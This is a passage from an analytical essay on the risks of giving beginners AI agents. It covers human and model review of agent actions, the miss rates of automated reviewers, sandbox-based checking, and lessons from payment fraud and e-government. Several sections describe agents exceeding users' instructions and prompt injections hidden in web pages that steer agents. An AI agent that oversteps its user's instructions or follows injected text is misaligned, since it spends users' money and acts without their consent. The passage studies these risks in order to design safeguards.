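Premise 2 is partly right. People who don't understand a task are worse at noticing when an agent has done it wrong, and beginners are less likely to know how to stop an agent that ignores them. But in the Python experiment, even advanced programmers missed 43% of silent errors. Experienced Claude Code users also turn on full auto-approve about twice as often as new ones, and a third of practitioners say they have become less careful.

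I think the second reading, that nearly everyone is poor at supervising agents by approving prompts, is closer to the truth for routine approvals. If so, a campaign's speed adds less damage, because the extra practice people get in a slower campaign doesn't reliably make them better at it. The risk also lasts longer, because slowing growth ends the shortage of competent users only if people become competent with time.

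Human supervision still helps. In Yan's experiment, people who were asked to approve every action blocked more than half of the overreach, with no training. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate visitors into choices such as accepting hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these patterns when supervising an agent. They often avoided them by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which a beginner can do as well as an expert.

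But participants focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page. Eight of them described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing what it did. They were better at reacting to something odd than at finding a problem the agent never showed them. The same contrast appeared in the Python experiment, where people readily noticed errors when the checks failed visibly.

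Yan has released the software for the simulated day, so a researcher could fairly easily test the two readings directly by running it with three groups: people who have never used an agent, people who have used one for everyday errands for six months, and programmers who use one daily. If all three groups blocked about 60% of the overreach, waiting for beginners to gain experience would achieve little.

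### Letting a model approve the actions

If people approve too much, a company can have another AI model check the agent's actions instead. Claude Code's "auto mode" works in four steps, according to Anthropic:

1. Fixed rules allow low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the current project.
2. A fast filter checks everything else and errs on the side of blocking.
3. If the filter flags an action, the model considers it again more carefully and either allows or blocks it.
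4. After a block, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, which makes it harder for a prompt injection to manipulate both the agent and the reviewer. A separate check scans those pages and files for signs of an attack.

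Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases were all actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which a model may miss more often.

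In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A programmer who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work may not mean that the agent can overwrite the work's history. Beginners may have this problem more often because they tend to give vaguer instructions. If Doreen asks her agent to "sort out my trip", the reviewing model has to guess whether that includes travel insurance.

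Outside tests have been less favourable. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing systems, including auto mode with a different model as its reviewer. On one set of 682 tasks, 14.8% to 21.2% ended in harm, depending on the system. On a second set, where harmless-looking commands ran tools containing destructive code, the harm rate was 35.3% to 94.1%. Most of these systems judged the text of a command, which can be identical whether the tool deletes temporary files or the whole project.

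Wu and colleagues built an alternative called Caper, which first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and checks what happened. If the reviewing model rejects the result, Caper discards the copy. This reduced the harm rates to 6.7% and 7.8% and blocked only 1% of harmless versions of the second set of tasks. Wu and colleagues designed that second set themselves to target the weakness that Caper addresses, so other researchers should test Caper too.

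Caper is also much better suited to code than to Doreen's errands. It can undo a deletion in a copy of her files, but not an email that has reached her sister or the purchase of a non-refundable ticket. Caper prevents these irreversible actions by cutting the copy off from the internet, but an agent needs the internet to buy anything.

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the user would otherwise do. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would skip all prompts, but "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where mistakes could do serious harm. Most beginners probably fall between people who skip all prompts and people who review carefully. If the 17% applied to Yan's simulated day, about 1.2 of the seven overreach actions would get through, compared with 2.8 for people who handled every approval themselves. This is only an illustration,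 because coding actions and travel errands are different.

Companies are now choosing automatic review for many of their users. Cursor turned it on by default for new users, though Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate for it. Anthropic made the same change in Claude Code in August. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's testing. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to new sessions in most Claude apps on several of its plans. This brings automatic review to people who have never written code, but the published miss rate comes from programmers at one company.

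I expect automatic review to protect most beginners better than a stream of prompts would, so it is the strongest evidence in this section against premise 4. But it could encourage people to give agents more to do. If review halves the share of overreach that gets through and Doreen gives her agent three times as many errands, she ends up with 50% more unwanted actions.

The results would also depend on what happens after the model flags something. In Yan's experiment, the model caught everything and people then approved nearly half of what it flagged, so for many actions a company should block the action instead of asking the user. Reading private messages unrelated to the errand is a good candidate for blocking. If Doreen wants that, she can type a new request, which takes more thought than pressing "allow". The ride to the airport is different, because the user asked for it and only needs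 to check the price and time. To treat the two differently, the reviewing model has to identify what the user requested, which is the judgement that auto mode most often got wrong.

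## Mobile payments: rapid adoption, approved transactions and fraud

In Yan's simulated day, people approved actions they should have refused, but nobody lost money. Mobile payments show what happens when hundreds of millions of people use their phones to approve real transactions that are hard to undo. India has the most useful data because its government publishes figures for both payments and fraud.

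### Approving a payment in the wrong direction

An instant payment moves money from one bank account to another within seconds. On India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the payer picks a person or scans a shop's code, types an amount and enters a PIN. The recipient can immediately transfer the money elsewhere, so victims of fraud rarely get it back. According to Business Today's *Digital payment frauds* (2026), 6.66% of the ₹35.9 billion involved in reported digital payment fraud between April 2021 and September 2025 was recovered.

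Until October 2025, UPI users could also send each other "collect requests", which Business Today's *NPCI to tighten UPI rules* (2025) describes as a way to ask another account holder for money. A friend could use one to claim a share of a restaurant bill. A thief could use one like this:

1. Meena advertises a second-hand fan for ₹1,500.
2. A "buyer" agrees to the price and says the money is on its way.
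3. Meena's phone shows a collect request for ₹1,500, and the buyer tells her to enter her PIN to receive it.
4. She enters the PIN and sends him ₹1,500.

UPI users don't need a PIN to receive money, so anyone who knows that and remembers it in time is safe from this scam. The message on Meena's phone was accurate, but she misread it because the thief had already told her what it meant. Doreen could make the same mistake if she were waiting for a refund and her agent asked her to approve a payment to the same company.

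Most payment fraud in India now works by deceiving people into approving a payment themselves, according to *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank. Thieves rarely take over accounts any more, which RBI credits to banks' security measures, such as requiring a second proof of identity. That requirement stops a stranger with a stolen password, but it doesn't stop a fooled customer from approving a payment.

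### How India came to pay by phone

On 8 November 2016, the Indian government cancelled the two highest-value banknotes, which made up 86.4% of the cash in circulation by value. People had about two months to deposit the old notes in a bank, but new notes were scarce. For a while, many people found it easier to pay electronically than in cash.

*Shocks and Technology Adoption* (Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti, 2023) studied how the cash shortage affected the country's largest digital wallet, an app that shops could join at very little cost. Some districts ran shorter of cash than others, partly because they had fewer of the bank branches that distributed new notes. More shops joined the wallet in the districts with the worst shortages, and new shops kept joining at a faster rate after cash returned.

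Crouzet and colleagues think the effect lasted because a wallet becomes more useful as more people use it. They estimate that adoption would have been 45% lower without this feedback. The shock raised adoption most near cities where the wallet was already common, so it may have widened the gap between regions. In their model, a cash shortage that was half as severe but faded half as fast would have raised long-run adoption by about 20% more and spread it more evenly.

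This is good evidence that a campaign can bring people in sooner, which is part of premise 1. It probably applies less to agents, since Doreen's agent can book a train whether or not her friends have one. But if many people used agents, railways and shops would have a reason to accept them, which would make agents more useful to everyone.

People also spent more after the switch. Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Digital Payments and Consumption*, found that monthly spending rose by 3% for every 10 percentage points more that people had relied on cash beforehand. Spending stayed higher after cash returned, apparently because people notice digital spending less. They would probably notice it even less if an agent paid in the background, so some users may overspend even without fraud or overreach by the agent.

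UPI launched in August 2016, a few months before the shock. The government encouraged digital payment with cash prizes, and since 2020 shops have paid no fee on ordinary UPI payments. Prokerala's *UPI transaction volume surges almost 13,000-fold in a decade* (2026) reports that transactions grew from 17.8 million in the year to March 2017 to more than 241 billion in the year to March 2026.

### Did fraud outpace adoption?

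The table combines UPI transactions from Outlook Money's *UPI Transaction Value Reaches Rs 314 Lakh Crore In FY26* (2026) with fraud figures that the government gave to parliament. The fraud figures up to March 2025 come from the Ministry of Finance's *Rise in Cybercrimes and Fraud linked to UPI* (2025), and the latest ones from Kashmir Life's *UPI Frauds Spike to Rs 3867 Crore* (2026). (A lakh is 100,000 and a crore is 10 million.)

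| Year, April to March | Transactions | Reported fraud cases | Cases per million transactions | Money involved in fraud | Fraud per ₹100,000 paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 46.0 billion | 407,000 | 8.9 | ₹2.4 billion | ₹2.9 |
| 2022–23 | 83.7 billion | 725,000 | 8.7 | ₹5.7 billion | ₹4.1 |
| 2023–24 | 131.1 billion | 1,342,000 | 10.2 | ₹10.9 billion | ₹5.4 |
| 2024–25 | 185.9 billion | 1,264,000 | 6.8 | ₹9.8 billion | ₹3.8 |
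| 2025–26 | 241.6 billion | 1,629,000 (to 15 March) | 6.7 | ₹12.3 billion (to 15 March) | ₹3.9 |

The last row slightly understates fraud because the transactions cover the whole year but the fraud figures stop 16 days early. If fraud continued at the same pace, the full-year rates were about 7.1 cases per million transactions and ₹4.1 per ₹100,000, both a little higher than the year before.

Total harm clearly rose. Between the first year and the last, fraud cases quadrupled and the money involved grew fivefold.

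Whether the average payment became riskier depends on the measure. Cases per million transactions fell by about a fifth, but fraud per rupee paid rose by about 40%, partly because the average payment shrank from about ₹1,830 to ₹1,300. Someone who starts buying tea through UPI adds hundreds of safe transactions a year, which lowers the fraud rate per transaction even if they are no better at spotting a scam.

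Harm per user would be more informative, but calculating it requires the number of users in each year. Outlook Money reports 554.9 million users for June 2026, which suggests that about one user in 330 reported a fraud over the previous financial year. Since fraud cases quadrupled, cases per user fell only if the number of users more than quadrupled.

No official figures show what share of UPI users were beginners. Growth in transactions slowed from 82% in 2022–23 to 30% in 2025–26, so the share of beginners probably fell. Fraud per transaction peaked in 2023–24, when growth had already slowed, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain the pattern very well.

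Other official series give very different totals. The monthly figures in RBI's *Payment System Indicators* (2026), which cover all types of domestic payment, add up to about ₹43 billion of fraud in 2025. The national cybercrime portal, where victims file complaints, recorded ₹229 billion that year. Both series include about 2.8 million cases, so they differ mainly in the amount of money. The portal's total was ₹5.5 billion in 2021, but some of the increase since then may reflect more victims knowing where to complain.

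The reporting rules for a third series changed in July 2024, and banks now include only payment fraud committed against the bank itself, so totals from before and after the change are not comparable. TaxGuru's *Rise in Digital Payment Frauds* (2026) reproduces the government table, in which cases fall from 293,239 in 2023–24 to 5,997 in 2025–26. Anyone measuring harm from agents should settle on a definition of an incident before a campaign starts and keep to it, or a change in reporting rules could be mistaken for a drop in harm.

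Average losses also understate what older victims lose. ANI's *Cyber Fraud* (2026) reports that 103,488 senior citizens filed complaints in 2025 about losses totaling ₹40 billion. They accounted for about 4% of the portal's complaints but 17% of the money lost, and lost nearly five times as much per complaint as the average victim, perhaps because they had more savings to steal. A campaign aimed at older people could therefore cause more financial harm per user than a general one, even if older users make no more mistakes than anyone else.

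### What India's safeguards achieved

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, first capped collect requests between individuals at about ₹2,000. Eastern Mirror's *NPCI bans P2P collect requests in UPI from October 1* (2025) reports that fraud involving these requests fell dramatically after the cap, but gives no figures. NPCI stopped processing the requests altogether on 1 October 2025.

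The ban had no visible effect on total fraud. Figures in the two official replies to parliament work out to about 4,400 reported UPI fraud cases a day from April to November 2025, and about 5,400 a day from December to mid-March. Across all payment types, RBI counted one fraud in every 81,445 payments in July 2025 and one in every 80,847 in July 2026.

The ban may still have been worthwhile. If the cap had already made collect requests unattractive to thieves, little of this fraud was left to prevent, and some thieves probably switched to other scams. Meena no longer has to remember which way the money moves in a stranger's collect request, but she still has to recognise the next scam. A company that removes a dangerous feature from an agent should likewise check whether total losses fall, not only losses from that feature.

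In April 2026, RBI also proposed a one-hour delay for transfers of ₹10,000 (roughly $100) or more between individuals, during which the payer could cancel. Such payments make up about 45% of fraud cases reported to the portal but 98.5% of the money, so the delay would have covered nearly all the losses while leaving small payments instant.

A delay gives victims time to calm down, call a relative or notice that the thief's story makes no sense. But RBI acknowledged that thieves might persuade victims to use the exemption for urgent payments. It dropped the compulsory delay in November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026), so India won't soon have evidence on whether such a delay works.

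Under the November draft, customers could instead choose a trusted person to approve large transfers, and the bank would cancel any transfer not approved within an hour. This could help someone under pressure from a caller, because the trusted person isn't on the phone with the thief. But it would be voluntary and wouldn't apply to UPI transfers.

Some protections work without the customer doing anything. In May 2025, India's telecoms department launched a risk indicator that alerts banks and payment apps to phone numbers linked to fraud. Governance Now's *₹5,000 crore saved from suspected financial fraud* (2026) reports the department's estimate that the indicator prevented more than ₹50 billion of suspected losses in fifteen months. That is more than all the fraud in RBI's figures for 2025. The estimate probably overstates the money saved, since some blocked payments may have been legitimate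 and some thieves may have tried again another way.

It is much harder to tell how much users learned. The Siasat Daily's *Digital payment fraud in India remains low despite record transactions* (2026) quotes an RBI official who credits technology, regulation and growing awareness together for the low fraud. RBI has run 1,489 training programmes on electronic banking, but the government doesn't keep central records of what it spends on fraud awareness, and its figures don't separate people who attended from those who didn't.

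Banks could test whether users learn to avoid fraud by comparing the fraud losses of new UPI users with those of similar people who have used UPI for five years. A company that runs a managed agent could easily make the same comparison, because it knows when each customer signed up.

### Brazil's limits and El Salvador's bonus

Brazil's central bank launched Pix, an instant payment system, in November 2020, made it free for individuals and required the larger banks to offer it. By the end of February 2022, 67% of Brazilian adults had sent or received a Pix payment, according to Duarte and colleagues (2022) in *Central banks, the monetary system and public payment infrastructures*.

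Criminals soon began kidnapping people and forcing them to send money by Pix. In October 2021, the central bank limited transfers between individuals to 1,000 reais (then about $180) from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. Customers could ask for a higher limit, but their bank had to wait at least 24 hours before raising it.

Training doesn't help someone held at gunpoint, but the waiting period stops them from raising the limit on the spot, so they have much less to hand over. A kidnapper could still wait until morning or steal something else, and no study seems to have measured how much the limit alone reduced losses. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a spending cap that takes a day to raise, so that neither a prompt injection nor a hurried user could remove it immediately.

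In November 2021, Brazil added a refund mechanism. A victim complains to their own bank, which asks the recipient's bank to freeze the money and return it if the complaint is justified. At first the mechanism covered only the first account that received the money, so thieves could defeat it by quickly moving the money to another account. The central bank later extended it to trace money through further accounts. Refunds still depend heavily on how quickly somebody notices the fraud, which is a problem if an agent pays while its user is asleep.

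In September 2021, El Salvador's government launched Chivo, a wallet for dollars and bitcoin, and gave everyone who signed up $30 in bitcoin. In *Are cryptocurrencies currencies?* (2023), Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten report a survey of 1,800 households. Many people downloaded Chivo for the bonus, but more than 60% of those who did stopped using it once they had spent the money. Almost nobody downloaded it in 2022.

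India's cash shortage and El Salvador's $30 bonus were both temporary, but only the shortage had a lasting effect on adoption. It led both shops and customers to use mobile wallets, and each group's use gave the other more reason to use them. Most Salvadorans had little reason to keep using Chivo once they had spent the bonus. If South Korea offers vouchers for AI for All, its sign-up figures could also include many people who leave within weeks.

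The $30 bonus also attracted thieves. Some Salvadorans tried to sign up and found that a stranger had already used their identity number to claim it. Cristosal, a human rights organisation, collected hundreds of complaints. A government that pays people to adopt an AI agent needs to check identities carefully, because a false account could give a thief access to official services as well as the reward.

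### Do refunds reduce fraud?

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and payment companies have had to refund most people who are tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half. The sender's bank may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud.

The rule moved losses away from victims. The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced it, reported that victims got back 86% of the money lost in cases the rule covered during its first three months.

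The refund rule's effect on the amount stolen is less clear. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade association, cases of this kind of fraud fell by 20% in 2024 and losses by 2%, but the rule applied for less than three months of that year. In the first half of 2025, cases were 8% lower than a year earlier, while losses were 12% higher. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show what would have happened without refunds.

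Refunds might make customers less careful, since they have less to lose. Refunds also give banks a strong reason to stop suspicious payments, and making the recipient's bank pay half gives it a reason to close thieves' accounts. British banks may now also hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours, according to RBI's discussion paper. They gained this power at about the same time as the refund rule, so it would be hard to separate the effects of refunds and delays.

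### When an agent starts the payment

An agent's permission prompt can fail in the same way as a payment approval, because someone else's story can mislead the user about what they are approving. RBI's figures suggest where to set the limits, since payments of ₹10,000 or more account for almost all the money lost. A company that asks Doreen to approve every £2 bus fare would use up her attention on the payments that matter least.

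But if the agent starts the payment, Doreen may not see it at all. In the collect-request scam, a thief has to persuade each victim separately. With a prompt injection, he can hide text on a web page for thousands of agents to read. Agents don't panic when a caller claims to be the police, but they can follow an instruction that any person would find absurd.

Identity checks also weaken. A PIN helps show that the account holder approved a payment, because nobody else should know it. If Doreen gives her PIN to an agent, the bank can no longer tell her approval from the agent's. The agent should have its own card or login, with a separate limit, so that the bank knows who is paying.

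A delay helps only if someone reviews the payment before it goes through. An hour's wait might give Meena time to doubt the buyer, but it won't help Doreen if she doesn't know that her agent has paid anyone. The bank should therefore notify her directly, not through the agent. Singapore's banks already impose a 12-hour cooling-off period when a customer sets up banking on a new device or pays someone for the first time. Banks could do the same when a customer connects a new agent.

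According to MK in *RBI draft mandates 'Stop Switch' to curb payment fraud*, India's proposed "Stop Switch" would let customers block all future payments they start, and any new standing instructions, with one tap, but it would leave existing recurring payments in place. If an agent had already signed its user up for a monthly subscription, the user could press the switch and still be charged. The draft would also let customers set limits per payment, per recipient and per day, which would suit agents well. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) proposes to introduce these controls in July 2027.

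Some security experts would rather keep agents away from bank accounts for now. Hed Kovetz told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026) that he would love an agent's help, but that agents could be exploited or exceed their instructions. A small prepaid balance would be a reasonable compromise for beginners, because it would limit the loss from either problem.

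### Who bears the loss?

New Indian rules show how unprepared payment law is for agents. RBI's *Local Area Banks – Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) sets out who bears the loss from fraudulent payments made on or after 1 January 2027. It applies to small local banks. *RBI Revises Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Transactions* (2026), by the law firm Fox Mandal, describes parallel rules for commercial banks. The last two rows of the table apply the rules to cases they don't mention.

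| What happened | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The bank's security failed | The bank |
| Another company in the payment chain failed, and the customer reported it within five days | Not the customer |
| The customer carelessly gave away a PIN | The customer, apart from possible compensation for a small loss |
| A thief made another payment after the customer had reported the fraud | The bank |
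| A thief hijacked an agent that had the customer's login | Unclear |
| The agent misunderstood the customer and bought the wrong thing | Probably the customer |

Under the rules, a customer who gives payment credentials to "another person" is negligent. Software isn't obviously a person, but a bank could argue that giving an agent a PIN is just as careless. The customer could reply that the company running the agent was at fault, since the rules treat a failure by a third-party app provider as a breach for which the customer isn't liable. The bank has to prove that the customer is liable, which helps the customer in doubtful cases.

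The rules are harder to apply when an agent makes a mistake. If it books a train ticket for the wrong day, nobody has committed fraud. The customer might argue that she never authorised that ticket, but she did ask the agent to buy one.

The compensation for careless customers is also small. It pays 85% of the loss, up to ₹25,000, and applies only to losses of up to ₹50,000. Customers can receive it once in a lifetime, and only for fraud in the scheme's first year. RBI estimates that nearly 92% of the money in reported fraud comes from payments above ₹50,000, so the scheme can cover at most about 8% of it.

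British and American rules leave similar gaps. Britain's refund rule covers bank transfers that a criminal tricked someone into making, so it wouldn't help Doreen if her agent bought the wrong ticket with her card. Under long-standing American rules on electronic transfers, if a customer gives someone access to an account, that person's payments count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. If the same rule applied to agents, users would be responsible for most payments that went beyond their instructions.

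South Korea's planned terms for AI for All are more promising because they would require the companies that run the agents to investigate reports and handle compensation. Each company chooses its agent's defaults, sees the same failure across many users and can fix it for all of them. It should pay when its agent spends money the user didn't ask it to spend, or exceeds a limit the user has set. Doreen would pay for the mistake if she approved a wrong date in a clear prompt, but the company would pay for travel insurance the agent added without asking. To settle such disputes fairly, both sides would need a record of what Doreen asked for, what the prompt showed her and what the agent bought.

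## E-government: compulsory adoption and reliance on helpers

India's cash shortage pushed people towards mobile payments, but they could go back to cash once the new notes arrived. Some governments make a digital service compulsory, even for people who can't manage it alone. Many users ask somebody else to do it for them.

In supervision by proxy, a relative, an official or a paid installer sets up or runs someone else's account. With an AI agent, the helper might also choose the permissions, answer the prompts or check what the agent bought. Premise 4 is that helpers and other protections don't make up for the skill that beginners lack, and compulsory services are a good place to test that.

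### Formal authority and shared passwords

Suppose Doreen's nephew offers to look after her account. She can tell him her password in ten seconds. He can then do everything she can, and the company can't tell his actions from hers. If they fall out, he could change the password before she does.

The company could instead give the helper formal authority, with his own login and only the rights the user agrees to. It then has a record of who did what, and the user can withdraw his access without changing her own. The French state built Aidants Connect on this principle for social workers and other professional helpers. The person being helped agrees which kinds of paperwork the helper may do and for how long. The helper signs in under their own name, and the system logs what they do.

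Formal authority takes longer to arrange, so people in a hurry will share passwords unless the official route is nearly as easy.

### Denmark's Digital Post

In 2014, Denmark automatically enrolled every citizen without an exemption in Digital Post, a mailbox for messages from public authorities. According to Life in Denmark's *Digital Post*, the official guide for residents, people receive it from age 15 and must read it. A message might be about a hospital appointment or a child's place in day care, so missing one can matter a lot.

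People who can't use Digital Post can get letters instead. The eight grounds for exemption include a disability, limited Danish, having no computer or smartphone at home, and difficulty getting the electronic ID needed to log in. There is also a general category for special circumstances. The applicant goes to a municipal office, shows identification and signs a form, but doesn't have to say which ground applies. Someone who can't go in person can send a helper with a signed power of attorney.

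The exemption is a good model because it doesn't expire and, since June 2023, has also exempted people from many of the government's online forms, so they don't need a separate exemption for each one. They can also ask for paper copies of any unopened messages from the past six months, which partly makes up for applying late. But the exemption doesn't cover banks, insurers or certain public authorities, and people who struggle with forms still have to know it exists.

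People in Denmark who want to stay digital with some help can also formally give someone read-only access to their Digital Post. Users log in with MitID, which also opens their online banking, so a daughter who borrows her father's MitID to look for a hospital letter could move his money as well. With read-only access, she can see his messages through her own login but can't act in his name. City of Copenhagen's *Digital Post* tells residents to book an appointment with Citizen Service to set up the access. This is slower than sharing a login, but it gives staff a chance to check that the father agrees.

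In March 2015, about 4.2 million people were enrolled and half a million were exempt, or roughly 11% of the total. By the first quarter of 2026, the exempt share had fallen to about 4.7%, with 4,860,331 people registered and 238,479 exempt, according to the Agency for Digital Government's *Digital Post User-Data*. Some people probably learned to use the mailbox, but the share could have fallen even if nobody had, because many of the oldest people exempt in 2015 have since died and younger people have replaced them.

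Many people enrolled in digital post don't read it. The Copenhagen Post's *Quarter of a million people ignoring their digital post* (2015) reports that about 250,000 people had not responded to messages, and about 172,000 of them had never opened the mailbox. Some had only received payslips, which they didn't necessarily need to check. Most of the group were young, disadvantaged or didn't speak Danish. Søren Skaarup, who wrote a doctorate on e-government, said the young were good with technology but didn't understand bureaucracy, and suggested reaching them through their parents.

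People who are good with phones can still need a helper. A 19-year-old might set up an agent in two minutes and then let it file a tax form that they don't understand and the agent has misread.

It is much less clear how many people rely on help. The agency's user data count exemptions but not registered people whose relatives read their post, with or without formal access. The Agency for Digital Government's *Numbers and Statistics* (2025) reports that 93% of people who receive Digital Post feel safe using it to communicate with the authorities, but this doesn't show how many manage it themselves, since a father whose daughter handles everything may also feel very safe. People in Yan's experiment similarly felt in control while letting a lot of overreach through.

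### Paying by fingerprint in India

A Danish helper with read-only access can't do much harm. In India's Aadhaar-enabled payment system, the helper operates the machine. Aadhaar is the national identity number, which the government links to a person's fingerprints. The system lets people withdraw money from their bank accounts at a village shop, without a card, a PIN or a phone:

1. The customer tells the shopkeeper her Aadhaar number, her bank and the amount she wants.
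2. The shopkeeper enters these into a handheld device.
3. The customer puts her finger on a scanner.
4. If the fingerprint matches, her bank debits the account and the shopkeeper hands her the cash.

Withdrawing cash from a shopkeeper by fingerprint is very useful to someone who can't read or lives far from a bank. But she depends on the shopkeeper to enter the right amount and to tell her truthfully what the screen shows. A dishonest shopkeeper can enter ₹2,000 when she asked for ₹1,000, or pretend the first scan failed and charge her again. Her fingerprint proves only that she was there, not that she knew what she was approving.

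In 2020, *The Indian Express* reported that middlemen in the state of Jharkhand had collected people's fingerprints and identity details, applied for government scholarships in their names, and kept most of the money. Some families thought the small sums they received were charity from Saudi Arabia. In several police cases, thieves worked without the victim present, copying fingerprints from property documents on government websites and making silicone casts to fool the scanners.

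These frauds need different safeguards. In 2023, the identity authority introduced stronger checks that a scan comes from a living finger, which helps against silicone fingerprints but not against an operator who lies about the amount. Since January 2026, the Reserve Bank of India has required banks to vet and monitor operators more closely, including through new identity checks on operators who have been inactive for three months. These rules target dishonest operators, though a bank may not notice one who steals small amounts.

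People can also lock their fingerprints so that nobody can use them for payments. They usually do this online or by phone, so the customers who rely most on a shopkeeper are probably the least able to use the lock, and may have to ask the shopkeeper to do it. A text message from the bank after each withdrawal would help more, as long as it goes to a phone the shopkeeper doesn't control and somebody reads it.

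### How Koreans came to install banking software

South Korea required people who banked online to install programs on their own computers that could read files or intercept typing.

The requirement began as a reasonable response to the American government's limits on the strength of encryption in browsers sold abroad in the 1990s. South Korea developed its own cipher, SEED, and in 1999 passed a law giving digital certificates the same legal force as handwritten signatures. Browsers didn't support SEED, so banks added it through ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that let web pages run programs on a user's computer. Certificates became compulsory for online banking and many online purchases in 2002.

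Customers had to install more software after a bank theft in 2005, in which a hacker recorded a customer's typing to steal a certificate password. The government changed the rules in 2006 to require security programs, including protection against such keyloggers. *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* (Kim, Huh and Anderson, 2011, revised from their 2010 report) describes customers having to install an antivirus program, a firewall and keystroke encryption as well as the encryption plug-in. Kim, Huh and Anderson found no other country that forced customers to install specific security software.

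Kim and colleagues thought these programs improved security modestly at best. The firewall ran only during banking, so malicious software could wait until the customer logged off. Certificates didn't protect customers much either. In one case, two hackers used keyloggers to steal passwords and took 450 million won (about $386,000) from 86 accounts.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 379 volunteers who had used Korean online banking. When asked whether they knew why the plug-ins were on their machines, 32% said they knew exactly, 49% said they knew roughly, and 19% said they had no idea. More than two-thirds felt uncomfortable with the service most or all of the time. Of the 80 who had also used a foreign bank's service, 24 preferred the Korean one, 14 of them mainly because it felt more secure. Kim and colleagues suggest that some users assume a service that is hard to use must also be hard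 to defraud, though 14 people are far too few to show that difficult software reassures the public.

They proposed regulating the result and letting banks choose the method. If banks had to reimburse defrauded customers, they would have a reason to find out which protections worked. This strengthens the case for making companies pay when their agents overreach.

### The requirement outlived the law

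In 2015, the year Microsoft began to abandon ActiveX, the government removed the legal duty to install these programs, but most financial companies kept requiring them. *A Case Study of the 2016 Korean Cyber Command Compromise* (2017) notes that even many government services still needed software that its makers had stopped supporting.

The new programs no longer relied on ActiveX. Yun, Jeong and colleagues, in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, explain how they work:

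1. The customer opens the bank's website, and a script on the page tries to contact a program on the computer.
2. If nothing answers, the site sends the customer to an installation page. At most large banks, a customer who refuses can't log in.
3. Once installed, the program starts with the computer and keeps running in the background.
4. The website sends the program requests that the browser would normally block, such as reading a certificate file.

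The last step is the dangerous one. A browser keeps web pages in a "sandbox", away from the rest of the computer, because any page might be malicious. These programs open a way around the sandbox, and other websites can use it if the program doesn't properly check which site is making the request.

Yun and colleagues found 19 vulnerabilities, which they grouped under four design problems.

| Design problem | What an attacker could do |
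|---|---|
| The programs trust web pages too much | Use the protection against keyloggers to record what the customer types |
| They weaken encrypted connections | Steal a master key and use it to impersonate websites |
| They bypass the browser's sandbox | Put a file on the computer and run it |
| They allow tracking | Identify a visitor or their device |

The developers have since patched these flaws, but North Korean hackers had already exploited other flaws in such software to break into 61 institutions. Patches also reach customers slowly because each bank or public service distributes its own copy. Yun and colleagues found one bank offering a May 2019 version of a program while another offered a version from January 2023.

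They then surveyed 400 people who matched Korean internet users in age and sex. Of the 378 who banked online, 97% had installed the software and the rest weren't sure. But 59% of all respondents didn't understand what it did, and only 15% knew that it ran all the time. Nobody mentioned that most banks' software also collects information about the computer to detect unusual transactions. About 52% would not have used the software if it had been optional.

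In a separate check of 48 people's computers, Yun and colleagues found an average of nine such programs, and 24 on one machine. More than half of the participants had a version from 2022 or earlier. Almost all were in their twenties, so old age doesn't explain the neglect. The usual ways of uninstalling a program left parts of it behind, so many users couldn't easily remove the programs completely.

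This is some of the best evidence for the worrying version of premise 3. More than twenty years after certificates became compulsory, most people still didn't understand software that nearly all of them had. Although people don't need to understand every program they use, someone who thinks a program runs only while they are banking has no reason to update or remove it.

A government plan from October 2025, summarised by the law firm Shin & Kim, would gradually restrict the installation of security software and rely more on multi-factor authentication and on AI that detects unusual activity. A year later, 9 of 19 banks still required customers to install programs, according to figures a lawmaker presented at a parliamentary hearing. Lim (2026) reports in *"은행 보안 프로그램이 해킹 통로"* that the head of the financial regulator promised to discuss improvements with other agencies. A default chosen for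 a campaign in 2026 could last as long as the software requirement has, because banks and shops would build their systems around it.

### Did compulsion teach people to accept prompts?

Neither survey tested whether years of compulsory installation taught Koreans to click "yes" to any prompt. To test this, a researcher would have to show people a prompt they could safely refuse and record what they did.

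The surveys show that people installed software they didn't understand, but refusing meant losing access to their bank, so we can infer little from this about what they would do on an unfamiliar website. They didn't come to like the software either. *TouchEn nxKey* (Palant, 2023) describes a browser extension with more than 10 million users and an average rating of 1.3 out of 5.

There is even a little evidence that people habitually accepted prompts only when banking. In a second survey by Kim and colleagues, about half of the 261 bank customers used another browser for everything else and switched to Internet Explorer only when a bank required it. People who had learned to accept every prompt everywhere would have had little reason to switch. The respondents were unusually young and well educated, though, so other customers may have been less careful.

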